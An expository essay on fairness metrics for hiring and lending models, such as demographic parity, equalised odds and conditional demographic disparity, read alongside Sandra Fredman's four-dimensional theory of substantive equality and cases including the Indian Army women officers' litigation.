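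If the groups are equally able, an employer that made no errors would select the same share of each. Any gap in selection rates must come from the evidence or how the employer used it, and demographic parity removes the gap whatever its source. Friedler and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a rule that equalises outcomes does not create a gap between the groups.

In the hiring example, the labels cannot be accurate if the groups are equally able, because the base rates would then match, and they are 50% and 30%. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) makes the same point about student grades. However, both assumptions can be false. If 40% of group B is actually qualified, the labels exaggerate a real difference, and a flawless selector would take 500 people from A and 400 from B. The ratio of selection rates would be 0.80, between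 the 0.60 that the labels imply and the 1.00 that parity requires.

Friedler and colleagues also allow another reading of "we're all equal". The groups may differ in ability today, but the decision-maker should treat them as equal because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the local school. They treat the two readings as one axiom because the mathematics is the same. But the first reading is a factual claim that better measurement could refute, while the second is a moral claim about who should make up for the effects of bad schools. An employer might accept the facts and still ask why that is its responsibility.

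### When demographic parity is morally justified

*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) separates the two readings by adding an earlier stage, the potential a person is born with. Experience turns potential into ability, which an employer then measures. The paper uses "measurement bias" for distortion in that measurement and "life's bias" for the unequal experiences that turn equal potential into unequal ability.

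An example from the computer scientist Reuben Binns illustrates the difference between measurement bias and life's bias. In it, women have worse records of repaying loans than men. Lenders may have let men pay late without recording it, which is measurement bias. Or women may be more likely to be single parents and so find repayment harder, which is life's bias. In the second case the records are accurate, and a bank that relies on them predicts correctly.

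The moral argument for parity is that people should not lose out because of things they are not responsible for. A woman is not responsible for a bank's leniency towards men, or for social arrangements that leave more women raising children alone. If the first is a reason to correct the bank's decisions, so is the second. This suggests that demographic parity should be used if and only if the groups have equal potential and the gap between them comes from measurement bias or from unjust life's bias.

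The word "unjust" is needed because not every influence on ability is a wrong. Parents who read bedtime stories to their children may help them at school, and the habit may be more common in some cultures than in others. Some philosophers think the resulting advantage is never unjust. Luck egalitarians, who object to any disadvantage that people did not choose, disagree. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the applicants and still disagree about whether parity is required.

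Hertweck and colleagues argue that even this careful rule fails, and they give a counterexample in each direction. In the first, poverty caused by discrimination forces one group to live near polluting factories, so more of its babies develop a severe disorder. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes migraines, and a test predicts perfectly who needs it. Doctors who follow the test treat this group more often than others. The cause of this gap is unjust, but nobody has a complaint about the gap itself, because those who need the treatment get it and nobody else would want it.

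In the second counterexample, drones rescue people from a flood. One group lives mostly in the crowded city and the other in the suburbs, and injustice did not cause this difference. Sending every drone where it is likely to save the most people could make a city resident ten times as likely to be rescued as a suburban resident. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness requires more equal chances of rescue, although they would accept a compromise between equal chances and the number of lives saved.

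The first example does little to weaken the case for parity in hiring, because it depends on healthy people not wanting the treatment, whereas most rejected applicants did want the job. The flood case is less certain, as the paper acknowledges, since a reader who wants to save as many people as possible will reject it. Together, the examples still support the paper's conclusion that the choice of metric should depend partly on what a decision does for the people affected, and not only on how the gap arose.

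### Bias-preserving and bias-transforming metrics

Wachter and colleagues offer a simple test for telling which metrics rely on the labels. A metric is "bias preserving" if a classifier that reproduces every label without error is certain to satisfy it, and "bias transforming" if not. The test gives these results for the hiring example.

| Metric | Result for A | Result for B | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
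| Equal true positive rates | 100% | 100% | Bias preserving |
| Equalised odds | 100% and 0% | 100% and 0% | Bias preserving |
| Predictive parity | 100% | 100% | Bias preserving |
| Demographic parity | 50% | 30% | Bias transforming |

They applied the test to 20 metrics from a 2018 review and counted 13 as bias preserving. Two of the 13 qualify only if the classifier can make perfect predictions without using race or sex directly. The seven bias-transforming metrics include demographic parity and several based on causal models, in which the developer states which influences on an outcome are acceptable.

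In the dispute over COMPAS, ProPublica relied on error rates and Northpointe on predictive parity. Since a perfect predictor satisfies both, Wachter and colleagues regard the choice between them as an engineering decision about how to distribute mistakes. Both sides judged the predictions against recorded reoffending. But if police are more likely to arrest one group for the same crime, that record is biased.

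Labels in hiring have similar problems. A person may fail probation because colleagues were hostile, even though the result of probation seems more objective than a manager's opinion.

The test for a "bias transforming" metric is weaker than the name suggests. The category contains every metric that predictions matching the labels perfectly might fail, so it would include a rule that group B must receive half as many jobs as group A. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a metric in this category is not automatically suitable. They value these metrics for requiring someone to decide openly which inequalities are acceptable. Someone who chooses equalised odds has also made that decision, by accepting the labels, but may not realise it.

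They think EU law favours bias-transforming metrics because they read its purpose as substantive equality. In their view, legislators banned indirect discrimination to gradually reduce inequalities that equal treatment leaves in place. Fredman, one of the scholars they cite for this aim, does not think equal results are enough. They then imagine a rejected applicant who sues an employer over its hiring model.

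The applicant must first show that a neutral practice puts her group at a particular disadvantage. Wachter and colleagues argue that she could do this easily if the employer used a bias-preserving metric, because an accurate model of that kind repeats whatever disparity the past data contain. She would only need to show that the disparity existed. The employer would then have to prove that its practice served a legitimate aim and that no less harmful means was available. Wachter and colleagues doubt that the employer could prove this, since it could have used a bias-transforming metric instead.

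This last step is the weakest, because a court would compare practices rather than metrics. A screener adjusted for parity is an alternative only if it serves the employer's purpose about as well. It may not if the labels are reliable, but if they are unreliable, the employer will struggle to show that it would lose anything by using the adjusted screener. The legal argument therefore depends on the quality of the labels as much as the moral argument does.

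Wachter and colleagues prefer a bias-transforming metric when a system makes decisions about people, in a field with a history of unacceptable inequality, under a legal system aimed at substantive equality. In the EU and UK, that would cover a large share of hiring and lending. They do not say that bias-preserving metrics are unlawful. They recommend using both kinds to diagnose problems, and their checklist allows either kind for decisions where no unacceptable inequality exists or where a court has already found the disparity justified. They also accept bias-preserving metrics when the label is a known fact, such as a biopsy result.

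### Conditional demographic disparity

The metric they prefer is conditional demographic disparity, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, adapted from earlier work by the computer scientist Faisal Kamiran and co-authors. It compares a group's share of the people who were rejected with its share of the people who were selected. Without any conditions, the disparity for group B is

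P(B | rejected) − P(B | selected)

In the hiring example, the screener rejects 550 people from A and 690 from B, so B makes up 690/1,240 = 55.6% of those rejected. It selects 450 from A and 310 from B, so B makes up 310/760 = 40.8% of those selected. The gap, calculated from the unrounded shares, is 14.9 percentage points. A gap of zero would mean demographic parity.

The conditional version makes the same comparison among people who share some attribute R, such as the type of job they applied for:

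P(B | rejected, R) − P(B | selected, R)

The auditor then averages the results, giving more weight to values of R with more applicants. Suppose the applicants in the example wanted two types of job, and most of group B applied for the type with fewer places per applicant.

| | Selected from A | Selected from B | B's share of rejected | B's share of selected | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
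| Technician jobs | 400 of 800 (50%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 18.4% | 21.6% | −3.2 |
| Office jobs | 50 of 200 (25%) | 200 of 800 (25%) | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0.0 |
| Average across job types | | | 49.2% | 50.8% | −1.6 |
| All jobs together | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 310 of 1,000 (31%) | 55.6% | 40.8% | 14.9 |

Within each type of job, group B does at least as well as group A. The large gap against B becomes a small gap in its favour, although no decision has changed.

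This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, occurs in real data. A well-known study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, found that the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Wachter and colleagues reanalysed figures for six departments, in which women made up 46% of those rejected and 32% of those admitted. Conditioning on department changed those shares to 40% and 42%. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

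The choice between the conditional and unconditional figures depends on why people applied for the jobs they did. If the firm in the example showed its technician adverts mainly to group A, job type is part of the discrimination, and conditioning on it hides the problem. If everyone saw the same adverts and chose freely, the unconditional gap may be a poor measure of how the firm selects applicants. Some people may doubt that such choices are free, but the hiring data cannot show what shaped them.

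A deployer could also condition on the label. Among applicants labelled qualified, group B makes up 37.5% of both the selected and the rejected. Among the rest, it makes up 58.3% of both, so the gap is zero. As Wachter and colleagues point out, equalised odds is a special case of conditional demographic parity, with the label as the condition. The same 2,000 decisions produce a gap of 14.9 points, −1.6 points or zero, depending on what the auditor holds fixed.

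A developer can abuse this freedom by choosing the condition that gives the best result. Wachter and colleagues want deployers to publish the figures and the conditions they chose, and courts and regulators to decide which conditions are reasonable and how large a gap is acceptable. Publication helps only if someone has the knowledge and standing to object to the condition. Wachter and colleagues also hope that a suspicious gap will lead developers to change the criteria, for example by giving less weight to career breaks, rather than to hire people because of their sex.

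In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers under a demographic parity constraint and assessed them with conditional demographic disparity. They used three standard datasets, about defendants, incomes and law students. The method performed differently on each, and they concluded that whether the result is legally fair depends on the case and its justification.

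### Careless selection, small groups and real differences

Cynthia Dwork and co-authors, in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), object that an employer can meet demographic parity in bad faith. It might interview minority candidates it knows are under-qualified, so that interview rates match, and then hire only white candidates. Friedler and colleagues reply that an auditor should measure the final hiring decisions, where this discrimination would show up.

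That reply does not address the worry of Hardt and colleagues about an employer that hires carelessly from one group. If the firm in the example picks 450 people from group B at random, it meets parity with group A but selects only about 135 of the 300 people in B labelled qualified, a true positive rate of 45%. An auditor who also checks true positive rates would notice. The firm can match A on both selection rate and true positive rate by selecting 240 qualified people from B and 210 others, but B's false positive rate is then 30%, compared with 10% for A. A defender of equal outcomes can therefore guard against careless hiring by requiring equal true positive rates as well as parity, but cannot also require full equalised odds, and the firm may lose accuracy. Parity also allows levelling down, in which the firm meets the target by hiring fewer people from A.

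Another objection is that a group's share of the population may be the wrong benchmark for hiring. Half of a country's adults may be women, but an employer can't infer from that how many women want to be welders or live near the factory. Demographic parity as defined here partly avoids this problem because it compares selection rates among applicants, rather than a firm's staff with the population. However, someone still has to decide whether the comparison covers everyone who applied, only those with the required licence, or everyone who saw the advert. A firm that discourages women from applying looks better when the comparison covers everyone who applied than when it covers everyone who saw the advert.

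Comparing rates protects small groups better than some older tests. Wachter and colleagues found that European courts have often asked whether the protected group makes up most of the people disadvantaged. This works reasonably well for women, who are about half the population, but poorly for minorities. In a firm with 100 white and 10 Black employees, a rule that harms all 10 Black employees would pass this test if it also harmed 10 white employees. It would satisfy demographic parity only if it harmed all 100 white employees.

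Outcomes are harder to compare across intersections of groups than across single groups. If a firm has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men among its applicants, it could hire only white men and Black women and still select both sexes and both races at equal rates. An auditor must therefore check combinations, which quickly become small. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, three age bands and disability status give 60 combinations, so 2,000 applicants spread evenly would leave about 33 people in each. With an overall selection rate of 38%, the standard error for each combination is about eight points, so chance can produce large gaps. At the usual 5% significance level, 60 tests of a fair system would give about three false alarms. Wachter and colleagues suggest testing a group separately when there is prior reason to suspect bias against it and otherwise combining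 the results. This is statistically sensible, but it offers less protection to groups that face bias nobody has noticed yet.

The most serious objection to equalising outcomes is that base rates may really differ between groups. Friedler and colleagues accept that equalising outcomes then discriminates against the group that is better at the task, because its members receive worse decisions than less able members of the other group. The other group can suffer too, for example if its members receive loans they cannot repay.

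Defenders of equal outcomes can answer that a real difference between groups may still be unjust, and that the people it has harmed should not be disadvantaged by it again. That is a good reason for somebody to help them, but not necessarily for the employer to change its selection rates, and it does little for the better-qualified applicant who is passed over. Defenders can also answer that employers seldom know whether a difference is real. Wachter and colleagues argue that deployers should assume past inequality affected the data unless they can show otherwise.

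Either presumption can be wrong, and each error harms different people. If the labels in the hiring example are accurate and the firm selects 450 people from each group, it selects at least 150 unqualified people from B and rejects 100 qualified people from A. If the labels wrongly mark 200 capable people in B as unqualified and the firm relies on them, it rejects 240 of B's 500 capable applicants but only 100 of A's.

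## Fredman's four dimensions and her objections to both targets

Sandra Fredman, a professor of law at Oxford, thinks defenders of merit and defenders of equal outcomes focus too narrowly on who should get the job. People also suffer insults because of their race or sex, have no say in decisions that affect them, and live by rules that suit somebody else. In *Substantive equality revisited* (2016), Fredman argues that lawyers should pursue four aims together instead of looking for a single formula for equality. She acknowledges that choosing between conceptions of equality is a matter of values, not logic. She judges a conception by whether it can respond to the wrongs that women and other excluded groups experience, so readers who reject that test will find some of her objections weaker.

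Fredman proposed the four aims before the article, in a 2002 working paper for Britain's Equal Opportunities Commission and again in her book *Discrimination Law* (2011). In *Equality beyond dignity*, Albertyn and Fredman then applied them to South Africa, where they thought judges had reduced equality to the single value of dignity. Part of the motive was disappointment with existing law. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a collection on women and equality, Albertyn, Fredman and Fudge observe that countries have plenty of equality laws while inequality between women and men is growing.

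### Her objections to like treatment

The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in 1982 that "treat likes alike" is an empty rule. Once someone has decided that two people are alike in the relevant way, the word "equal" adds nothing. "All citizens have an equal right to vote" means the same as "all citizens have a right to vote". Fredman accepts that the rule does not specify which differences matter. For many years lawmakers thought they could legitimately distinguish women from men and Black people from white people. Political struggle changed this, and most constitutions and equality statutes now list characteristics, such as race and sex, that cannot justify worse treatment.

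Such a list still doesn't specify how well to treat anyone. A court once ordered the city of Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, four for white residents and one for Black residents. The city closed all five, and in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971) the US Supreme Court found no breach of equality, because the city had treated both races identically. Britain had a similar case in 2004, when the House of Lords ruled against a law that let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial, partly because the law did not cover British suspects. The government responded by taking a power to restrict the liberty of both foreign and British suspects.

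The philosopher Joseph Raz concludes from the possibility of levelling down that equality has no value in itself. Fredman concludes instead that a right to equality should aim to improve the position of the worse-off group.

Fredman next objects to the comparison that equal treatment requires. To show unequal treatment, a woman usually has to find a man in the same situation whom the employer treated better. Fredman follows the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon in saying that this makes men's lives the standard for everyone. Pregnancy is the clearest case, since no man is in the same situation. Courts at first compared pregnant workers with men who were ill, and Fredman thinks real progress came only when judges stopped looking for a male comparator. Ethnic and religious minorities face similar pressure to conform, because they can claim equal treatment most easily if they live as the majority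 does.

Fredman thinks that dominant groups have often set the terms of merit, even though it may look like a neutral standard. Her example is that employers assessing qualifications usually ignore the time women spend looking after children. A defender of merit could reply that employers should count this experience if it helps people do the job, and that whether it helps is a question of fact. That is a fair reply, but few employers have checked whether it helps, and training a model on their past decisions does not test this either.

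Finally, a claim of unequal treatment requires someone who treated the claimant unequally. Under the US Constitution, the claimant must prove that this person intended to discriminate. British courts do not require intent, but the claimant must still prove that she would have fared better if not for her sex or race. Fredman objects that prejudice often lies in the way institutions work, with no single person at fault. For example, when a training set combines the ratings of several hundred managers, no single manager is responsible for any prejudice in the combined data.

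### Her objections to equal outcomes

Fredman calls equality of outcome "equality of results", and she agrees that it solves some of these problems. A claimant need not prove intent, and an institution may treat people differently if this makes the outcome fairer. But someone has to decide which outcomes should be equal and what the benchmark is. An employer might plausibly aim for as many women as men in every grade, but it is harder to say whether its staff should also mirror the population in age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. The employer would also have to decide how to count white women against Black men, and where to count older women and disabled women.

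Equal outcomes also permit levelling down. The philosopher Derek Parfit avoided this problem by giving more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, rather than caring about the gap between people. Fredman finds this useful but incomplete. For example, a minimum wage gives every worker an absolute entitlement, but it does nothing for a woman who earns above the minimum and less than a man doing work of equal value. Fredman therefore wants to keep some concern with the gap itself.

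Her more serious objection is that the numbers can change while the institution stays the same. Women may reach senior posts by working as men have traditionally worked and paying other women poorly to look after their children. More women may enter an occupation just as its pay or status falls. In US schools that became racially mixed, the racial hierarchy often reappeared inside the school, and gaps in achievement remained. A hiring model that penalises career breaks could likewise reach demographic parity by selecting more women with unbroken careers, leaving women who had taken breaks no better off.

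This is a reason to treat equal selection rates as weak evidence, and Fredman says that a change in numbers can be positive to some extent. Defenders of demographic parity can accept this and add that an employer with no outcome target may have little reason to examine its criteria.

Fredman also criticises the justification defence in disparate impact law, which lets a disparity stand if the employer has a good enough reason for the practice. This is an objection more to how lawmakers have put the idea of equal outcomes into law than to the idea itself, since someone who wants equal outcomes could also oppose the defence. She proposes that even an employer with a good justification should have to help the excluded group meet the criterion, for example through training or childcare, or change the job, for example by offering flexible hours.

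### Her objections to equal opportunity

Fredman uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between procedural and substantive equality of opportunity to ask what a fair start requires. The procedural version only removes obstacles. An employer might stop recruiting by word of mouth, or drop a requirement unrelated to the job. More people can then apply, but those who couldn't get qualifications because of past discrimination still lack them, and a mother with no childcare still cannot take the job.

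The substantive version requires that people from every part of society have a genuinely equal chance of meeting the criteria. This calls for education, training and family-friendly policies, and possibly new criteria. Fredman cites the labour lawyer Bob Hepple, who argued that an employer does not offer genuine equality of opportunity if it applies an unchallenged standard of merit to people who never had the chance to acquire merit. Her example is a criterion that favours a continuous work history and so gives little weight to experience outside paid work.

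Fredman objects to the substantive version of equal opportunity because lawmakers rarely use it. This is a weak argument against the ideal, because a follower of Rawls could answer that lawmakers should write better laws. A stronger reason to go beyond equal opportunity is that many harms have nothing to do with competition. A woman who won her job fairly may still be harassed at work and have no influence over the rules there.

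### Why dignity did not solve the problem

Canadian and South African judges tried to give equality more content by basing it on human dignity. This rules out some levelling down, since a government that humiliates two groups equally still violates the dignity of both. But Fredman shows that judges can reach opposite results when they rely on dignity.

In the *Hugo* case (1997), an imprisoned father who was the sole carer of his children challenged President Mandela's decision to pardon imprisoned mothers of young children. Most of the South African Constitutional Court thought that the pardon did not seriously harm the dignity of fathers. Justice Kriegler, dissenting, thought that the assumption that women are the main carers was itself an affront to dignity and restricted both sexes.

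Dignity also became an extra hurdle for claimants. In *Gosselin* (2002), Canada's Supreme Court considered a rule that gave welfare claimants under 30 much less money unless they joined a work or education programme. The programmes had too few places, and many young people fell into poverty. The majority rejected the claim because it found that the lower payments did not imply that young people mattered less. In *R. v. Kapp* (2008), the court acknowledged that the dignity test had become a burden on the people it was supposed to help.

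### The four dimensions

**Redressing disadvantage.** On Fredman's approach, the poverty of the claimants in *Gosselin* would itself count as an inequality, whatever the government thought of young people. Disadvantage includes low pay, unemployment and poor access to credit. It also includes domination, a term she takes from the philosopher Iris Marion Young for structures that keep people from helping to decide what they do. A woman in a prosperous household may have no access to its income. Fredman also includes the lack of real opportunities to live in a way one values, an idea she takes from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. She does not treat every choice as proof that a person is not disadvantaged, because people adapt their choices to their circumstances. If women take insecure part-time jobs because they are expected to look after the children, the law should still remove the disadvantages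 of part-time work.

This aim is deliberately asymmetric. It applies to the group that has suffered the disadvantage, whereas a rule against classifying people by sex applies in the same way whether the classification helps women or men. Closing the swimming pools in Jackson would fail this aim because Black residents gained nothing. On this view, affirmative action is one way of achieving equality, so it does not have to be justified as an exception to it. The aim does not require numerically equal outcomes, and Fredman leaves open the point at which a group's disadvantage has ended. Fredman (2017), in *Reimagining power relations*, acknowledges that affirmative action tends to redistribute existing jobs and benefits, so one person's gain can be another's loss.

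**Countering stigma and stereotyping.** People can suffer humiliation or violence because of their race or sex even if they are well off. Fredman calls this dimension recognition, a term from Hegel that the philosophers Nancy Fraser and Axel Honneth developed. It refers to how people form their sense of who they are through the way others see them. Recognition concerns relationships between people, whereas a judge can treat dignity as something each person has in isolation.

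Her main example is *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954). The US Supreme Court found that segregated schools harmed Black children even if the buildings and other tangible resources were equal, because separation made the children feel inferior in the community. Fredman adds that recognition alone was not enough, because ending official segregation could not make education equal without better schooling and changes to the school system.

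**Enhancing voice and participation.** Elected politicians can safely ignore a group with few votes or none. In a 1938 footnote, the US Supreme Court suggested that judges should look harder at laws affecting "discrete and insular minorities", because prejudice can keep such groups from protecting themselves through politics. Canada's Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Andrews v. Law Society of British Columbia* (1989), when it extended the right to equality to non-citizens. Non-citizens had little political power, so lawmakers could easily overlook their interests.

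Courts can partly make up for excluded groups' lack of say in decisions, but Fredman also wants these groups to have more say in making those decisions, possibly through quotas in parliament. She is concerned with whether others hear their views and take them seriously, which the number of seats they hold does not fully measure. Participation also includes taking part in community life on equal terms.

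**Accommodating difference and changing structures.** Fredman wants institutions to remove the penalty for being different without requiring people to become the same. For example, a construction site may require hard hats, which a Sikh worker cannot wear over a turban. She thinks an exception for Sikhs is better than dropping the rule. In other cases she would change the rule for everyone. Employers have traditionally set working hours on the assumption that somebody else looks after the children, and an exception for mothers would leave that assumption in place. She would prefer hours that let both fathers and mothers help raise their children.

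Such changes cost money, and the legal scholar Mark Kelman argues that claims for accommodation must compete with other uses of that money. Fredman replies that somebody already bears a burden. If an employer doesn't adapt a building, the burden falls on disabled people, while society has long paid for arrangements that suit the majority. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the present arrangement as free. It doesn't show that the total burden is the same whoever bears it, so an employer still has to compare the cost of a change with the burden it would lift from the people it helps.

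### Why she does not rank them

Fredman gives none of the four aims priority, because pursuing one alone can undermine another. Free school meals in Britain improve the diet of poor children, but in the research she cites, about 20% of eligible children did not take them. A third of the pupils surveyed, and more than two-fifths of the parents, mentioned embarrassment or fear of teasing. Policymakers concerned only with disadvantage would stop at offering the meals, but if they also considered stigma, they would try to provide them without showing the other children who was poor.

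In other cases the harms reinforce each other. South Africa once limited child benefit and old-age pensions to citizens. In *Khosa* (2004), Justice Mokgoro found that the rule deprived permanent residents of money and marked them as inferior. This is also why Fredman does not treat poverty alone as discrimination. She leaves it to other rights, such as social security, and applies the right to equality when poverty is combined with stigma, exclusion or structures that keep people poor.

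When the aims conflict, Fredman looks for a compromise that takes account of all four. But she holds that an institution should not accommodate a religious or cultural practice that violates people's basic humanity, and that sexism, racism and homophobia have no claim to accommodation. Recognition seems to override the other aims in these cases, even though there is no formal ranking. It is less clear how to resolve closer cases within the framework.

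For these reasons she calls it an "analytic framework" and not a definition. It offers criteria for assessing a law or policy and working out how to improve it, rather than a list of conditions that a judge could check to declare a practice equal or unequal. One of her examples is a welfare scheme that pays poor families on certain conditions. The scheme may reduce poverty, but an assessor should also ask whether it promotes equality for women and, if not, how to redesign it. Her article does not cover how far other rights or the public interest may limit equality, because she thinks lawyers should establish what the right to equality is before balancing it against anything else.

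### The framework in legislation and at the United Nations

The University of Oxford's *A fresh approach to assessing equality in human rights law* describes the framework's international influence as growing. The university has an interest in saying this about its own professor, but two legal texts follow the four aims closely. Section 149 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to several goals when they make decisions. In 2018 the UN committee that monitors the disability convention issued General Comment No. 6, which describes "inclusive equality" as having four dimensions.

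| Fredman's aim | Goals in the Equality Act 2010, section 149 | UN disability committee, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Redress disadvantage | Remove or minimise disadvantages | Redistributive dimension |
| Counter stigma and stereotyping | Tackle prejudice | Recognition dimension |
| Enhance voice | Encourage participation where it is unusually low | Participative dimension |
| Accommodate difference and change structures | Meet different needs | Accommodating dimension |

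The UN text uses almost the same names as Fredman's dimensions, so her influence is easier to see there than in the British Act. The Act places most of these goals under equality of opportunity, and Fredman cites it as a source for her fourth dimension, so the borrowing probably went both ways. The Act is also weaker than her framework, since a public body can consider a goal properly and still decide against it. Neither text clearly requires structural change, since meeting different needs may involve only exceptions to an existing rule.

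### Merit and women officers in the Indian Army

A dispute in India tests Fredman's criticism of merit in detail. Indian Army officers on short contracts can compete for a permanent commission, which lets them serve until retirement age. For decades women in most branches could not compete. After a Supreme Court ruling in 2020 opened the competition to them, a special board assessed 615 women commissioned between 1992 and 2009, using the same criteria as for men and comparing them with the last man selected. Some of the women went back to court. In *Lt. Col. Nitisha v. Union of India* (2021), the judges found that these apparently neutral criteria put women at a disadvantage. They ordered the army to give a permanent commission to every woman who had reached the 60% pass mark and met the medical standard, and 507 women received one.

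The Supreme Court of India explained the problem with the scores at greater length in *Lt. Col. Pooja Pal and others versus Union of India and others* (2026), a case about younger officers. Of the 100 marks available, 75 came from annual reports in which superiors graded officers from 1 to 9. Superiors could give only a few 9s, and most officers received a 7 or an 8. When these reports were written, army policy let most women serve for no more than 14 years, so a top grade would have made little difference to a woman's career, while a man's future could depend on one. The court concluded that superiors had kept the top grades for men.

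Small differences in grades had large effects. If the army converted grades to marks in proportion, an officer who averaged 7 instead of 8 lost 8.3 marks, more than the 5 that the selection board could award at its discretion. In the first two groups of women to compete directly with men, 34% and 27% received a permanent commission.

The army replied that the board had assessed anonymous files, so it could not have favoured men. A lower tribunal had agreed that the women had less merit. The Supreme Court rejected the army's argument because the superiors who wrote the reports knew whom they were grading. It compared anonymising the files to adjusting a camera lens to improve an old photograph. A developer makes the same mistake by deleting the sex column from a training set but keeping biased ratings as the label.

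The court treated only some differences between men and women as causes of the gap. The army had kept women off the Junior Command Course, which men could attend after six years of service. The court rejected the women's argument that this had lowered their score for courses, worth up to 10 marks, because that score was an average over the courses an officer had taken. But it found that missing the course had reduced the women's discretionary marks, because board members looked at an officer's whole record.

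The evidence on the annual reports is less direct. The judges relied mainly on what superiors had reason to do, and did not compare the grades of similar men and women statistically. One check would have been the grades of women in the army's legal and education branches, who became eligible for permanent commissions earlier. Grades closer to men's would have supported the court's explanation, although the work in those branches is different.

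The remedy avoided levelling down. The court refused to let the army's cap of 250 permanent commissions a year block relief for the women, so it could help them without taking commissions from men who already had them. An employer with a fixed number of jobs cannot do this. The relief was still limited. Down To Earth's *Supreme Court widens doors to permanent commission for women in armed forces* reports that some women who had already left would receive pensions as if they had served for 20 years, but no arrears, and that the court refused to grant notional promotions.

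These rulings are good evidence for Fredman's view that a merit score can carry earlier discrimination forward. They are weaker evidence that lawyers need all four dimensions, because a court could reach the same result with the older idea of indirect discrimination.

### MacKinnon's reply

MacKinnon, whose work on the male norm Fredman uses, replied to her in the same issue of the International Journal of Constitutional Law (2016). MacKinnon sees hierarchy, in which one group has power over another, as the core of inequality. A list of dimensions can obscure this hierarchy because people may treat each item as a separate problem. In *Equality* (2020), MacKinnon also puts hierarchy at the centre and uses sexual harassment law to illustrate the difference between formal and substantive equality.

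Harassment illustrates the disagreement. A lawyer using Fredman's framework could say that harassment causes women to lose jobs, degrades them, discourages them from speaking and persists because of how workplaces operate. MacKinnon's objection implies that even if all four statements are true, they omit men's power over women, which connects them. It also suggests that a firm could report some progress on each dimension while men continued to hold all the positions of power.

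In a rejoinder, Fredman maintained that no single principle is enough. Her original article already accounts for hierarchy by counting domination as a form of disadvantage, and it cites MacKinnon on the point. Fredman and MacKinnon agree that neutrality between dominant and subordinate groups is not the goal, so their dispute is mostly about whether one idea should organise the rest. Hierarchy better explains why the different harms so often fall on the same people, but the separate dimensions are more useful to someone designing a policy, who might know that poor families lack power but not realise that children are too embarrassed to take a free lunch.

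### The objection from formal equality

Other critics reject the move away from like treatment altogether. Fredman notes that conservative justices on the US Supreme Court regard substantive equality as highly problematic. In *Substantive equality cannot override formal equality*, van Staden (2017) argues that formal equality remains the basis of the constitutional guarantee in South Africa, where courts accept that the constitution protects both kinds of equality, so the law must still apply to everyone without regard to race or sex.

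Van Staden takes substantive equality to mean that the government should make people more equal in material wealth. That describes only part of Fredman's first aim, and it gives no reason to oppose a wheelchair ramp or a consultation with refugees. But his main point does count against her asymmetry. If an employer may prefer members of a disadvantaged group, someone outside the group may lose a job without having wronged anyone. Fredman also doesn't say when disadvantage has ended, so that person cannot know how long the preference will last.

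Canadian lawyers have had a similar argument about *Andrews*, the case on non-citizens, which the law professor Bruce Pardy listed among the worst decisions since 1967. *In Defence of Substantive Equality* (Hartery, 2019) replies that one can accept substantive equality without agreeing with everything judges have done with it. Fredman answers that the supposedly neutral position already favours some people, because working hours, buildings and public holidays suit the groups that had the power to shape them. This is a stronger reason to change those arrangements than to prefer one applicant to another.

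A defender of formal equality could accept much of what the Indian judges decided because, according to the judges, superiors graded men and women by different standards and the army openly kept women off a course. The defender and Fredman would disagree more about the earlier example of a screener that rejects everyone with a long career break. If people with such breaks perform worse in the job as it stands, they have no complaint under formal equality. Fredman would still expect the employer to find out whether training or different hours would let them do the job as well as others.

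## Measuring disadvantage and stereotyping in a deployed model

An employer or lender that accepts Fredman's aims still has to decide what to measure. She wrote her framework for laws and policies, and nobody appears to have published a mapping from her dimensions to fairness metrics. The measures below for redistribution and recognition are therefore inferred from her text. Two works come close to such a mapping. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) brings substantive equality into the debate over algorithms, but draws on MacKinnon, Young and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, cite Fredman on stigma and match common metrics to harms. For example, they match demographic parity to the harm of not being selected.

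### Whether the disadvantaged group ends up better off

The redistribution dimension concerns whether people in the disadvantaged group have more of what they lacked once the system is running. Four figures help to measure this.

| Quantity | Data needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in selection rates | Applications, decisions and group membership | Whether anyone gained when the gap closed |
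| Change in the number of group members selected | The same records from before the change, or a trial run of the old system on the same applicants | Whether what they received was worth having |
| Value of what they won or lost | Loan sizes and interest rates, or pay, hours and length of contract | Later effects, such as default or dismissal |
| Position months later | Follow-up records on people the system selected and people it rejected | Harms that leave no record, such as having no say over household money |

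One of the first two figures can improve while the other does not. In the earlier hiring example, the screener selects 450 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 310 of 1,000 from group B. If the employer raises the threshold for A until the screener selects only 310 people from that group, the gap in selection rates disappears. But 140 people in A lose a job offer, and nobody in B gains one.

### Levelling down in machine learning

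Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that developers often level down without intending to. Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose 100 patients in each group will develop the disease.

| | Cases caught, white patients | Cases caught, Black patients | Gap | Cases missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
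| Original system | 80 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| More cautious predictions for Black patients | 80 | 70 | 10 | 50 |
| Equal rates by levelling down | 70 | 70 | 0 | 60 |
| Equal rates by levelling up | 80 | 80 | 0 | 40 |

In the second row, the developer has changed some uncertain predictions for Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk". This catches ten more cancers but leads to some unnecessary scans. In the third row, the developer has also changed some predictions for white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". The true positive rates are now equal, but no Black patient is better off than in the second row, and the system misses as many cancers as it did originally.

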